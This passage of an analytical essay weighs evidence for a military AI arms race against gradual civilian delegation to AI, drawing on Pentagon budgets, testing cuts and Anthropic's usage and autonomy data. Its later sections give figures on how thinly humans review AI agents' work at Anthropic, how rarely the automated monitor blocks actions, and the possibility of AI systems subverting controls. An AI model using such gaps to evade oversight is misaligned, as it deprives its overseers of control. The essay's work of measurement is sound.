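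The Trump administration requested almost $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for the 2027 fiscal year. The group, which had absorbed the Replicator drone programme, had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described the increase as apparently the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

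The Pentagon's request quadrupled from the $13.4 billion it sought for autonomous systems in 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The increase on paper is more than 230-fold, but that comparison is less fair. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure "consolidates" all the department's work on unmanned systems, so much of the money had appeared elsewhere in earlier budgets.

Even the earlier figure covered more than AI. Toh and Ayoub explain that it included remotely piloted drones and left out AI inside other weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down the new request:

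| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |
| Total | 53.6 |

Only 8% of the money is labelled for autonomy itself. Some of the drones in the first row may choose their own targets, but others may need a pilot for every flight.

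Congress has also not agreed to pay. The administration put the $53.6 billion into a separate $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called this "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate's regular spending bill offered $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. In December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the package would probably not pass, though he still hoped to find the money through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

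The package also contained $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about 3% of the administration's total defence request. Congress has not passed it. If it had, Scharre's figure of 1% would be badly out of date, but for now the request is much better evidence of a change in the administration's ambitions than of a change in spending.

Obligations, the money the Pentagon has legally committed, would show more. By the end of the 2026 fiscal year, it had obligated $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion it received under a 2025 budget law, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hurst*. The published figures are broken down by military department, not by type of weapon, so they don't show what share went to autonomous weapons. Any public total would also be too low because it would omit secret programmes, while headlines about budget requests overstate spending when Congress rejects those requests.

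Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that without the extra money the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones. Doing so would be stronger evidence of its priorities than a request for new money, because the armed services rarely give up weapons willingly. It still wouldn't show whether the reason was fear of a rival or the low price of drones.

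### Approvals and waivers

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires two reviews for certain autonomous weapons, and three senior officials must give their approval at each. A rising number of approvals would be direct evidence that the Pentagon was moving towards weapons that select their own targets. Civilian firms would not affect this number, even if they delegated all their decisions to AI.

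A waiver could reveal even more, because the Pentagon has to explain it. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice has to include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last. If the reason were that China was about to field something similar, the notice would be nearly conclusive evidence of an arms race. The notice should be unclassified, although it can have a classified annex, but the law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish it.

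Counts of approvals would also depend on definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If officials narrowed the definition, the number of approvals would fall even if the weapons stayed the same. The rewrite of the directive, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, could similarly reduce the number of waivers, since the Pentagon needs no waiver from a requirement it has removed.

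Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". He cited more capable technology, changing threats and lessons from the war with Iran, according to *Drawing the Line* (2026), an essay on American military AI from a Fudan University research centre in Shanghai. Only the second reason refers to what rivals are doing.

Some senators are asking for basic information. Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption of AI against the risk that an enemy could trick American weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians (Gallego, 2026). A bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would require the Pentagon to report autonomous weapons incidents to Congress.

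As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any of the most advanced AI models inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Toh and Ayoub describe a project that comes fairly close, a successful entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for directing drone swarms. Its developers planned a prototype in which a commander would still give the orders aloud and an OpenAI model would translate them into instructions for the drones.

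### Cuts to testing

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, roughly in half and gave it seven days to make the cuts. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. They also found that the Pentagon had set up none of the three bodies that Congress had authorised to test and oversee AI, although the deadlines had passed.

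Fewer testers now have to evaluate systems that change more often. If machine learning alters how an autonomous weapon operates, the directive requires new tests to confirm that the weapon is still safe, according to a Congressional Research Service (2026) primer. Kane and Chaudhry think no Pentagon office can independently evaluate language models on the scale required. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

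Testing is relatively visible because outsiders can learn how many people an office employs and how many programmes it oversees. The motive for the cuts is less clear. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office, but civilian agencies with no foreign rival had the same policies, so those losses may not be evidence of an arms race. The 100 programmes may also include ships and radios that contain little AI, so the number could overstate how much AI testing has stopped.

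A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 is more clearly connected to other countries' weapons. It speeds up approval of defences against drones, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Dropping a duplicate review may reduce safety only slightly, but the faster approval is a response to weapons that enemies already have, as the ky term in Richardson's equation requires.

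A US Senate committee's draft defence bill could weaken testing further. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to conduct operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The people responsible for getting the weapons into service would then also help judge whether they were ready.

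### Deadlines and the reasons for them

Hegseth announced in September 2026 that he wanted a new Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing its commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the officials in charge promising to act "with urgency". They described the mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does. They did not name a rival in the quoted passages.

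When Hegseth announced the command, he gave technology and price as the reasons, telling troops that "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" had spread accurate, inexpensive weapons, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee instead justifies its spending by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But that justification covers the whole defence budget, including weapons unrelated to AI.

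In 2023 the Pentagon set a deadline for Replicator, a program meant to counter China, and then missed it. This is still the clearest example of a deadline aimed at a rival. Officials publicise deadlines, which makes them easy to see but also makes deployment look further along than it is. Deadlines are more useful as evidence after they pass, because outsiders can then ask what was delivered.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

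On 9 January 2026, Hegseth sent commanders and senior officials an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). In its most quoted sentence, he writes that the danger of "not moving fast enough" outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment".

An article in Lawfare quotes this sentence with "between humans and AI" added in brackets after "alignment". Hegseth doesn't define the word, and the surrounding sentences are about how quickly the department learns and adopts technology, not how models behave. Lawfare's reading is natural, but he could also have meant imperfect agreement among the department's own offices. The sentence is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that he knowingly accepted AI that might not do what its operators intend.

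A less famous passage is better evidence that Hegseth was willing to give up safety work. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding, under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers". He tells officials to judge such trade-offs as if the country were at war, and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

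In his strategy, Hegseth uses the word "race" repeatedly and writes once of an "AI arms race". He refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" without naming a country, and believes the United States is already ahead. He also writes that accelerating American commercial innovation is fuelling the race. In Richardson's equation, commercial innovation at home belongs in g, which covers pressures independent of a rival's arms, while the wish to stay ahead of adversaries belongs in ky, the response to a rival's arms. The strategy contains both motives and gives no way to tell how much each contributed. Its classified annex might provide one if it describes what rivals have.

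The strategy is strong evidence that the Pentagon's leaders intend to move fast, because Hegseth signed it, addressed it to the people who had to carry it out, and set deadlines. It is much weaker evidence of what units do. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the leaders intend to put speed before testing, and that they are four times as likely to issue such a strategy if they do than if they don't. Suppose also that half of all units would cut their checks under leaders with that intention, and a fifth would under leaders without it. The strategy would raise her estimate that the leaders have that intention from 50% to 80%, but her estimate that a given unit has cut its checks would rise only from 35% to 44%.

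The results so far are mixed. Hegseth ordered the strategy's seven main projects to hold first demonstrations within six months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed that deadline and has not commented on the projects' progress. They also cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported getting security authorisation for a system in under six months, so the 30-day target seems unlikely to be met. But the Pentagon did enforce the strategy's "any lawful use" clause, cutting ties with Anthropic over it.

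The strategy could also distort later evidence. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI and told officials to base future funding mainly on measures of use and mission impact, but he did not ask for a count of errors. Units that want funding therefore have a reason to report heavy use, whether or not the AI is helping.

### Chinese procurement notices

Any evidence that China is responding would have to come largely from what its military tries to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The requests covered AI for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and the researchers found that the military wants such systems in every domain of warfare.

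Requests are evidence of what buyers want, and signed contracts are better evidence that they will get it. Another CSET study, cited by Fudan University, counted 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded by the Chinese military over the same two years. Neither the requests nor the awards show whether soldiers use the products, and the Chinese contracts from 2020 don't either.

Almost any modern army would want software that recognises targets, so a request for it may not be a response to Maven. A request would be stronger evidence of a response if it named an American system or sought a specific defence against one soon after its disclosure. Replicator is a possible test case because the Pentagon announced it in August 2023, about eight months into the period that Probasco and colleagues studied. A researcher could count Chinese requests for defences against drone swarms before and after the announcement,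 and compare them with all other requests for military AI.

If requests for defences against swarms rose from 10 a month to 20 while other requests rose from 100 to 150, the general increase would account for a rise to 15. The remaining 5 a month might be a response to Replicator or to the war in Ukraine, where both sides were using more drones during the same months.

CSET concludes from the procurement notices that China's use of prototypes and quick purchases should give US leaders more reason to speed up their own procurement. It also recommends responsible adoption and continued monitoring for early signs that China is putting the systems into operation. If officials follow the advice on speed, the US will be buying in response to Chinese requests and contracts rather than known deployments.

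### Looking for a response

The most direct test for an arms race is whether one side's fielding changes after the other discloses an advance or holds back. An analyst would count the systems the first side was fielding before the rival's action, then count again once it has had time to react. She would also check for a similar change in something the rival's action should not affect, such as the first side's purchases of office software. If the fielding of targeting systems and purchases of office software sped up equally, general enthusiasm for AI would be a likelier explanation than an arms race.

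Restraint is especially useful for this test because when one side slows down just after the other, there are fewer other explanations. New technology can make both sides speed up at once, but it rarely produces that sequence. The failure of the American drone request in Congress may provide a case. If Chinese planners increased their orders for drone defences after the request in April 2026 and reduced them once it was clear the money was not coming, that would be good evidence that k was well above zero. If their orders kept growing regardless, g would explain more. The test would fail if they expected the White House to find the money another way.

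Secrecy can also reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose Chinese spies learn of an American system in March, China starts building a defence in June, and the American public hears about the system in September. To outsiders, China will seem to have moved first. A response may take years, or differ in form from the system that prompted it. A state could answer a rival's drones with jammers or more missiles, and an analyst who counted only its drones would see no reaction.

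### Races against imagined weapons

States react to what they believe their rivals have, so y in the equation should be an estimate. If a government thinks its rival has m times as many weapons as the rival actually has, the term ky becomes kmy, and an overestimate has the same effect as a stronger reaction.

Suppose the reaction strengths k and l are both 0.06, and a and b are both 0.1. Both arsenals level off, because k × l (0.0036) is less than a × b (0.01). If each side believes the other has twice as many weapons as it has, the reaction strengths are in effect 0.12. Their product is then 0.0144, which exceeds 0.01, so both arsenals grow without limit in the model, although neither government has become more hostile. Americans made a similar error when they accelerated their missile programmes in response to a missile gap that did not exist.

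Inflated announcements could cause such errors today. The Fudan University essay cites the 1.3 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents that the Pentagon claimed for GenAI.mil, its site for office chatbots. The essay takes these figures, together with the Pentagon's new agreements for secret networks, as a sign that generative AI is spreading into more sensitive military work. The agreements support that conclusion, but the user figures mostly reflect unclassified paperwork. The essay is careful elsewhere, for example in declining to blame AI for the strike on the school in Minab. One university researcher's reading does not show what Chinese commanders believe, though they may well have read the same press releases.

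American beliefs about China have had similar effects. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2021 a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that China's plans and progress in AI "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Military planning probably adds to the problem. Sullivan argues that uncertainty about what AI can do encourages armed forces to prepare for the worst case, which means acting as if m were greater than 1.

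An arms race based on false beliefs could still lead to a loss of control, because each side would be deploying real, untested systems. An analyst therefore needs to know what each government thinks its rival has, which usually means seeing secret intelligence estimates. Publishing accurate deployment figures might slow such a race, but a government that relies on its rival's exaggerated fears for deterrence would have a reason not to publish them. Secrecy can also make m less than 1, if a state hides its systems so well that its rival underestimates them. The rival would then arm more slowly until it discovered the truth, and might have little time to test the systems it deployed in response.

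## Evidence that would point to civilian delegation

Even if every firm in a country used AI, there would be little delegation as long as staff checked everything it produced. The civilian-delegation pathway therefore predicts, besides high adoption, that more decisions will take effect without review, that people will check less as they come to trust the software, and that they will eventually lose the ability to take the work back.

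At the imaginary insurer, this might take ten years. Software starts by recommending decisions on claims, and a clerk reads every file. Later it pays small claims without review. Complaints are rare, so managers keep raising the limit on the claims it can pay. When clerks who can assess a claim by hand retire, managers don't replace them. The insurer would answer yes every year to a survey asking whether it used AI.

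### Measures of delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP. No statistical agency appears to publish the first two. Firms seldom record who "primarily" made a decision, and they might disagree about which decisions are major. AI's share of GDP would be a poor measure of delegation because, like AI companies' revenue, it includes work that people check.

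"Gradual Disempowerment" lists political metrics that include AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. Researchers could measure this complexity from public texts, but laws were growing more complex long before AI helped to draft them.

An organisation could calculate narrower measures from its own records:

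| Measure | How the insurer could calculate it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks handed over whole | Share of claims settled before anyone opens the file | AI companies' logs, which rarely show what happens to the output |
| Human intervention | Share of recommendations that staff change or stop | Logs, mostly for programming |
| Spending authority | Largest payment the software can make alone, and its yearly total | Almost none |
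| Time to restore manual work | Months until staff could handle all claims without the software | Almost none |

### Whole tasks in the usage logs

The best evidence on the first measure comes from AI companies' logs. Anthropic's Economic Index reports divide conversations into augmentation, where AI works with a person, and automation, where it performs the task directly. In the first report, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Later that year, eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that nearly eight in ten interactions were automated among businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

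OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* instead separates asking for information from "doing", which means having ChatGPT produce something. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. AI models classified the conversations in all of these studies:

| Study | Sample | What the models classified | Result |
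|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, February 2025 | Conversations in Claude's app | Automation or augmentation | 43% automation |
| Economic Index, September 2025 | Business traffic | Automation or augmentation | Nearly 80% automation |
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025 | About 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts | Asking, doing or expressing | About 40% doing |
| *Who's in Charge?*, 2026 | 1.5 million conversations in Claude's app | Potential to disempower the user | Severe in fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

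Automation in these studies isn't the same as delegation. If someone asks Claude for a letter and rewrites half of it before sending it, the conversation may still be classified as automation because the log ends when Claude produces the letter. The line is also hard to draw within a conversation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that the distinctions between delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth" were subtle.

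*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to showing what happens after Claude responds, because it found users who appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them. But it mostly concerns private life, and it measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

The share of tasks that people delegate entirely to AI has not risen steadily. In Claude's app, the share of conversations in which the user gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with little further exchange rose from 27% to 39% in the eight months to August 2025. By November, augmentation, where people work through a task with Claude, was again more common than automation, where they delegate it.

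The product affects how much people delegate. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy in each session from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for programming and other long tasks, than in chat and Cowork, a tool for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Some of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. Delegation could therefore rise because a company promoted a different product, even if its models had not improved.

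### Whether people still step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed public figures on human intervention. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions. We would expect this increase under the civilian delegation pathway if trust grows with experience.

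However, experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but not all interruptions are checks on Claude's work. About a third supplied missing information or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow or doing too much.

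Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) by agents its customers built. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so it treats the estimates as upper bounds. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

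People may intervene less because the software has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users may also get better at working with the software. PPC Land reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same kinds of task.

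The insurer could distinguish better software from weaker oversight by planting errors for clerks to catch. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice. If clerks caught 18 of 20 planted errors last year and 9 of 20 this year, their checking has become worse, however good the software is.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

The largest published increase in AI-led work comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4, the level at which it "leads" the work,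 for 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. If the supervisor really checks the result, the task isn't delegated. Strict delegation would be AL5, which Anthropic said Claude had not reached in any area it measured. The index doesn't show how carefully people supervise the 26%.

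Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate work done by another copy of itself, and agents that describe every step in writing may leave more records than people do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The exact figure deserves little confidence, though the bias would have to have grown a lot in six months to explain the whole increase.

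Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that people could read very little of this work. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its busiest internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about 1 in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People would therefore see about one transcript in every one to two million through this channel.

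Employees also supervise the agents they use, but their time is limited. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, agents working directly with employees put in six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so many people were apparently still deciding what happened next. If the waiting time fell sharply without better review tools, staff would probably be approving work less carefully.

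METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has also examined Anthropic's research from inside the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi relays METR's main estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. This supports the view that Claude is doing substantial work, but it doesn't show that people have stopped checking that work.

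Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Civilian evidence can be as hard to see as military evidence, especially when it has commercial value. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations check its measurements, which would help if they could publish their findings.

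Other developers could report comparable figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert controls. Such records would be better evidence than staff impressions. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions.

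The index is also weak evidence about ordinary firms, because Anthropic makes the tool, employs unusually skilled users and competes with other developers to build better models. Its experience suggests that an organisation can hand over work quickly, but automating AI research belongs to neither pathway.

### Delegation where there is no rival

None of these measures shows why an organisation delegated, but comparing sectors and countries can help an analyst infer the motive. If organisations delegate mainly to save money or produce more, delegation should appear in dental practices as well as defence companies, and in countries outside the US-China rivalry. If they delegate because they fear a foreign rival, it should be concentrated in military and related work in the rival states.

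| Where unchecked decisions increase | If the motive is commercial | If the motive is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers in Uruguay | Likely | Unlikely |
| Dental practices in the United States | Likely | Unlikely |
| Defence suppliers in the United States and China | Likely | Likely |

Finding delegation at the defence suppliers would not help an analyst tell the motives apart. If an analyst thought widespread unchecked refusals by Uruguayan insurers were 60% likely in the delegation world and 15% likely in the arms-race world, finding them would favour the delegation world by 4 to 1.

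She could also compare changes over time. If unchecked decisions rose from 10% to 20% at insurers and from 10% to 35% at defence suppliers in the same year, the general trend would account for 10 of the 25 percentage points at the suppliers. Fear of a rival might explain the other 15, particularly if the rise followed news of a rival's system. A smaller rise at defence suppliers would not rule out a race, because security approvals can delay those suppliers by a year or more.

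This comparison concerns why people use AI, not why they build it. The US–China rivalry may have encouraged spending that made models better and cheaper for everyone, including the Uruguayan insurer, but the insurer would still be delegating for commercial reasons.

Existing data allow only part of the comparison. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that economists conducted at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies included law practices, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking firm, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. One dental office had an AI agent answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. Interviewees mostly valued AI for increasing output rather than cutting costs, so a test that measured only savings would miss much of the commercial motive.

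These interviews are good evidence that firms with no foreign military rival give AI whole tasks for business reasons. They don't show how common this is, because all the companies were Anthropic customers in the United States and the economists chose them for variety. The economists also found that expert reviewers at one company objected when it tried to double their output with an automated approval process.

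Usage logs could cover many more organisations. In Anthropic's study of agents, software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. But even 2% of the sample would be about 20,000 calls. If those calls came from many different customers, they would be enough to compare human involvement in finance and customer service. Anthropic could publish that comparison without identifying anyone.

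The public data on countries mostly measure how much people use Claude. Anthropic found that Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, and Canada 2.9 times. The ratio was 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use closely followed income, which fits a commercial explanation, but richer countries could also pay for a race more easily. Indonesia and Nigeria would be better examples of countries without a rival than India, which has a border dispute with China.

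The same report's one result on delegation is that, after allowing for differences in the tasks, people in countries with low use per person were more likely to hand over whole tasks to Claude. That counts slightly against the idea that delegation is concentrated in the leading AI powers. However, early users in a poorer country may be unusual, and the report covers individual conversations, not decisions by institutions. It also leaves out China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

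### Are people handing over only trivial tasks?

Much of the evidence supports the objection that the logs mostly record people handing over work that hardly matters. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Claude judged most of the tool calls in Anthropic's study low-risk and only 0.8% irreversible. The 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, but then fell somewhat.

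But people also delegate harder work. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks than on simple ones. In the June Economic Index report, Claude had the least autonomy in arithmetic and translation and the most in work such as building apps, games and presentations. A complex task can still matter less than a simple one, though. A mistake in a game, for example, is less serious than a wrong figure in a dose calculation.

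Weighting tasks by their consequences would answer much of the objection. If the insurer's software settled 800 of every 1,000 claims alone, at an average of $200, and people settled the other 200, at an average of $7,200, the software would handle 80% of the claims but only 10% of the money paid. Raising the software's spending limit could increase its share of the money much faster than its share of the claims.

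Anthropic can't yet do this calculation for its customers. One group of actions in its study involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit and scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The customers and their banks would know. A regulator could ask firms for the total that their software paid, traded or refused without approval, which would be close to the measure of unsupervised spending that Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

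Small decisions can also add up. One wrongly refused dental claim is a minor problem, but if every insurer used the same model, it could wrongly refuse the same kind of patient everywhere. Each refusal would still get a low risk score in a log where refusals are rated separately.

### Could people take the work back?

It is hard to know whether delegation is reversible until someone tries to reverse it. A few interruptions offer partial evidence. After the data-protection authority in Italy forced ChatGPT offline in the country in 2023, researchers found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The recovery suggests that they could work without ChatGPT, but many people got around the block, and programmers had been using ChatGPT for only a few months.

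The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a weaker test because switching to other companies' models doesn't show whether officers could do the same work without AI.

Skills can fade even while people keep doing the job. A 2025 study followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth about 28% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. Confidence is a poor guide to such losses. In Anthropic's June survey, the people who delegated most to Claude felt that their skills were growing in value, which could be true even if they were getting worse at working without Claude.

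Reduced hiring may also make delegation harder to reverse, though more slowly. About two-thirds of the firms in *Working with AI* said they had hired fewer people because of AI, but only two said it had eliminated a role and cost someone a job. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires at Anthropic. Firms that hire few beginners may eventually run short of experts, but the shortage would not appear in employment figures for years.

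The insurer can estimate how long a return to manual work would take without switching off its software. If the software handles 10,000 claims a day and a trained clerk can handle 25, the insurer would need 400 clerks to replace it. If it has 40 and can train 60 more every six months, restoring manual work would take three years. Repeating the calculation each year would show whether that time was getting longer. The insurer could also give clerks 100 old claims without the software's recommendations and measure their speed and accuracy.

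Such estimates would probably be too optimistic. One insurer can hire clerks from its competitors, but insurers can't all do this at once, and the people who train clerks may have retired too. The estimates also leave out whether managers who could take the work back would accept three years of higher costs while rivals kept using AI. Much stronger evidence would come from an insurer or a public service that had tried to return to manual decisions and given up, particularly if it had kept enough trained staff to do the work.
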